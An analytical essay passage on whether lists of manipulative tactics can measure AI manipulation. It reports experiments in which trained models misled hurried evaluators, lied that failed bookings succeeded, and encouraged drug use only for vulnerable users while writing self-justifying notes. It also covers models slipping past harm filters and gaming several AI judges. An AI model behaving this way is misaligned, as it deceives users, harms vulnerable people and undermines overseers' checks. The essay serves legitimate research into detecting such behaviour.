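Invented identities can also mislead by their number. If twelve accounts each post a polite, reasonable comment in favour of the closure, readers might conclude that the plan has wide support in the town. That conclusion is unfounded if one program runs all twelve accounts, but no single comment contains the false claim.

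Lists of tactics can include false identities, and some already do. El-Sayed and colleagues list posing as a human and faking expertise among the features with the highest risk of harm. To label these tactics, however, the labeller needs to know who is speaking. A developer testing its own model before release knows that the speaker is a model, so it knows that any claim to twelve years of nursing experience is false. This makes false identity one of the easiest tactics for the developer to count. In public forums, this lack of information is a serious problem because moderators and other users may not know which accounts are automated. A rule requiring operators to disclose AI accounts would help more there than a better list of rhetorical tricks.

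### The same words with a different incentive

Lists also leave out why a model said something. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends the more expensive of two watches and adds, "You strike me as someone who values quality." The assistant may have learned the phrase from advertisements in its training text, its developer may have trained it to sell expensive watches, or the user may have mentioned that they care about quality. A list that includes flattery doesn't distinguish between these cases.

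*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) separates four things that people often conflate when they call a system manipulative.

| Concept | Question about the shopping assistant | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did influencing customers increase its reward in training? | The answer depends on the whole training set-up, including the data |
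| Intent | Does it plan its replies according to how they serve an objective? | Any plan is inside the model and hard to read |
| Covertness | Is the customer unaware of how it is trying to influence them? | Asking people about it may lead them to say yes |
| Harm | Would the customer have been better off without its influence? | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

Incentives to manipulate, covert influence and harm do not always occur together. An assistant may have an incentive to flatter but never learn to do it, perhaps because it had too little training. It may influence a customer covertly without harming them, for example by placing the better watch at the top of a list. It may also do harm through an honest error that its training did not encourage.

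Intent is the hardest thing for a list of tactics to capture. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal under which an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any of them. This definition is sensible for a person, but applying it to a language model would require knowing what the model expects and what it is trying to achieve, and researchers can't reliably determine either.

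Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the problem by leaving intent out. Under their definition, a model's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear.
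- The person was under pressure, because the model would impose some cost on them for refusing.

"Benefit" here means that the person's response improves the model's score on its objective, as when a customer's purchase counts as a success in training. This condition separates manipulation from error, because random misstatements about a watch's battery life would not consistently improve the assistant's score.

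This is a better test than intent because a developer knows what it rewarded. But outsiders often don't, so a journalist with a transcript couldn't apply it. The test is also less clear for models that learn by imitating text. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a model can learn manipulative habits from human writing, in which case the habits come from the data rather than from any reward for changing people's behaviour.

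Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition may be too broad. It could cover a sad story or a film with a misleading plot twist, and it covers graphic warnings on cigarettes even if they save lives. They would rather identify all such cases first and then decide which are acceptable. This is reasonable for a safety team looking for problems, but it would be unfair to publish the resulting count as a measure of how badly a model behaves.

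A list of tactics can help researchers detect the effect of incentives, even though it doesn't mention them. Jones and Bergen use the term "strategic deception" for deception that depends on rewards or instructions, so that a system misleads people when it gets a greater reward for doing so and otherwise tells the truth. Researchers can test for this by keeping the conversations the same, changing the incentive and counting the tactics again. If the shopping assistant flatters customers in 3 replies out of 100 when both watches earn the same commission, and in 20 when the more expensive one earns more, the difference is good evidence that the flattery depends on the commission, and researchers don't have to decide whether the assistant intended it.

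### Models that learned to mislead their evaluators

Two experiments from 2024 show how an incentive can produce misleading behaviour that no developer asked for. Both used small models that are now old, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current products, but the incentive is still common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training on human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short computer programs. For the questions, the reward came from a separate model that had learned to predict which answers people approve of. For the programs, the researchers imitated a hurried human reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

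They then asked people to judge answers and programs produced before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work that people approved, before | After |
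|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The work barely became more accurate in any of the three cases, so people approved more of it mainly because it looked better. In the first case, they ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

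The evaluators do not seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The researchers also trained a model that was rewarded for matching the true answers. When that model was wrong, it misled people far less often. This comparison is the best reason to think that the incentive, rather than training in general, made the original model more misleading.

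The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, and few people could read that much in the three minutes allowed, so the results apply to hurried reviewers. However, many of the people who rate chatbot replies are just as hurried.

Existing lists cover some of what the trained models did. They invented statistics, picked out misleading fragments of the passage, and made subtle errors about cause and effect. A labeller with plenty of time and access to the passage might have caught these. Other changes would not appear on a list of manipulative tactics. The earlier model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, while the trained model was consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers look for first, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote. Consistency and the absence of obvious mistakes are normally virtues,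 so it is hard to see how a list could include them.

In the other experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the drug use when users rewarded encouragement. In another, the model tried to book tickets but the bookings failed without users seeing the error, and it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

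In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their character descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Averages can hide this sort of behaviour. Suppose a model has 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with vulnerable users, and gives harmful encouragement in 90% of those 200 and in none of the others. The overall rate is 1.8%, about the rate at which DeepMind's judge flagged Gemini's replies when the model was only trying to help. A developer could easily dismiss it as noise.

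Williams and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original. The benchmarks presumably contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour. A list of tactics would have the same weakness, though because of the choice of test users rather than the list itself. If testers included vulnerable users and reported their results separately, the same list would show a rate of 90% for those users in this example.

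The models' written reasoning didn't reveal much either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, the notes usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that the notes may not reflect how the model produced its answer. This is a problem for scoring rules that look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning, as several in *CogManip* do, because a model that justifies every manipulative reply as good for the user could pass.

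All of this involved simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. But training for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic also rewarded users' approval, which supports the general mechanism. That case didn't show that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable people, so it doesn't support the more alarming result about the 2%.

### Does training against a list produce unlisted tactics?

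A developer can use a list of tactics to measure a model or to train it. Measurement alone is unlikely to change the model's behavior. But if the developer rewards a low count of listed tactics, the model will learn whatever lowers the count, which could include persuading people in ways the list doesn't mention.

The closest evidence comes from the booking experiment, where Williams and colleagues added a second model, GPT-4o mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. With the filter, the booking model no longer learned to lie about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The question looks considerate to a reader who doesn't know that the booking has failed.

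The researchers tried four versions of the filter. One had a general instruction to look for harm, one had a written set of principles, one gave a score from 1 to 5, and one used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. They failed in two ways:

- In the booking conversations, the filter often failed to recognise the subtler behaviour as harmful, so the model could go on learning it.
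- In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training didn't help much either, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the public benchmarks, which could have given a developer false confidence.

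Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems with other models as its judges. At first its answers improved. As training continued, the judges' approval kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had found ways of writing solutions that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. The judges were assessing correctness, not manipulation, so the result shows only that a model can find weaknesses that several judges share.

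None of these experiments trained a model against a list of rhetorical tactics. The filter in the booking experiment screened for harm in general, and a more precise list might work better or worse. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that a model punished for using straw men would switch to a tactic not on the list. For example, it might quote its opponent accurately but choose the least convincing sentence, or ask leading questions instead of making claims.

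There is also some evidence that a list can be useful. Phan and colleagues used their list of 38 techniques in training, where Gemini referred to it when scoring the model for rewards. The model improved greatly, according to GPT-5.5 and other judges as well as Gemini. However, those judges used the same list, so they might have reported an improvement even if the model had swapped listed techniques for unlisted ones. Anthropic's separate test doesn't settle this, because it measures whether a model helps both sides equally, not how it phrases things.

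Researchers could test the conjecture by training a model against 19 of the 38 techniques, chosen at random, and then counting how often it uses the other 19. If those became less common too, the model would have learned something more general than how to avoid particular techniques. An increase would suggest that it was substituting them for the ones it was trained to avoid. People who had never seen the list should also read some of the conversations and say where they felt misled, since a new tactic may not match any of the 38.

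Until someone does this, developers can keep the list they use for testing separate from the one they use for training. This won't remove the problem entirely, because a developer who releases the best-scoring version of a model is still selecting for a low count. But choosing among a few finished versions selects for it much less strongly than thousands of rounds of training would.

### Why lists are still worth using

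The strongest argument for lists is that they can be used before a model reaches the public. A developer can run thousands of test conversations, count the tactics and fix the model without misleading real users. Measuring harm means waiting until people have made bad decisions or running experiments in which they might. Counts don't reliably predict how far people's beliefs will move, but a developer who objects to manipulation itself still has reason to reduce the model's use of these tactics.

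Lists also help users object to specific statements. If a model distorts your proposal, you can reply, "I said Saturdays, not all week," and anyone can check the earlier message. You can't do much with the suspicion that the model's training rewarded it for disagreeing with you. Journalists and regulators can also quote a sentence that uses a named tactic and ask the developer to explain it.

A list of tactics could be useful during a conversation as well as afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that tells users about a model's manipulation while they talk to it, and tests whether the warning reduces how much their beliefs change. Such a tool needs names for the tactics it finds. "This reply may be appealing to guilt" gives a user a reason to reread the message, whereas a general warning that the model is manipulative might make them distrust good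 advice too. The labels would still need to be accurate, because people could learn to ignore the warnings after false alarms.

Finally, a list doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. A reader with the original message and enough time can recognise a straw man, whatever produced it. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and may continue to for a long time. Methods that look inside models could eventually help, but they aren't a dependable alternative yet. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did no better than chance on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.
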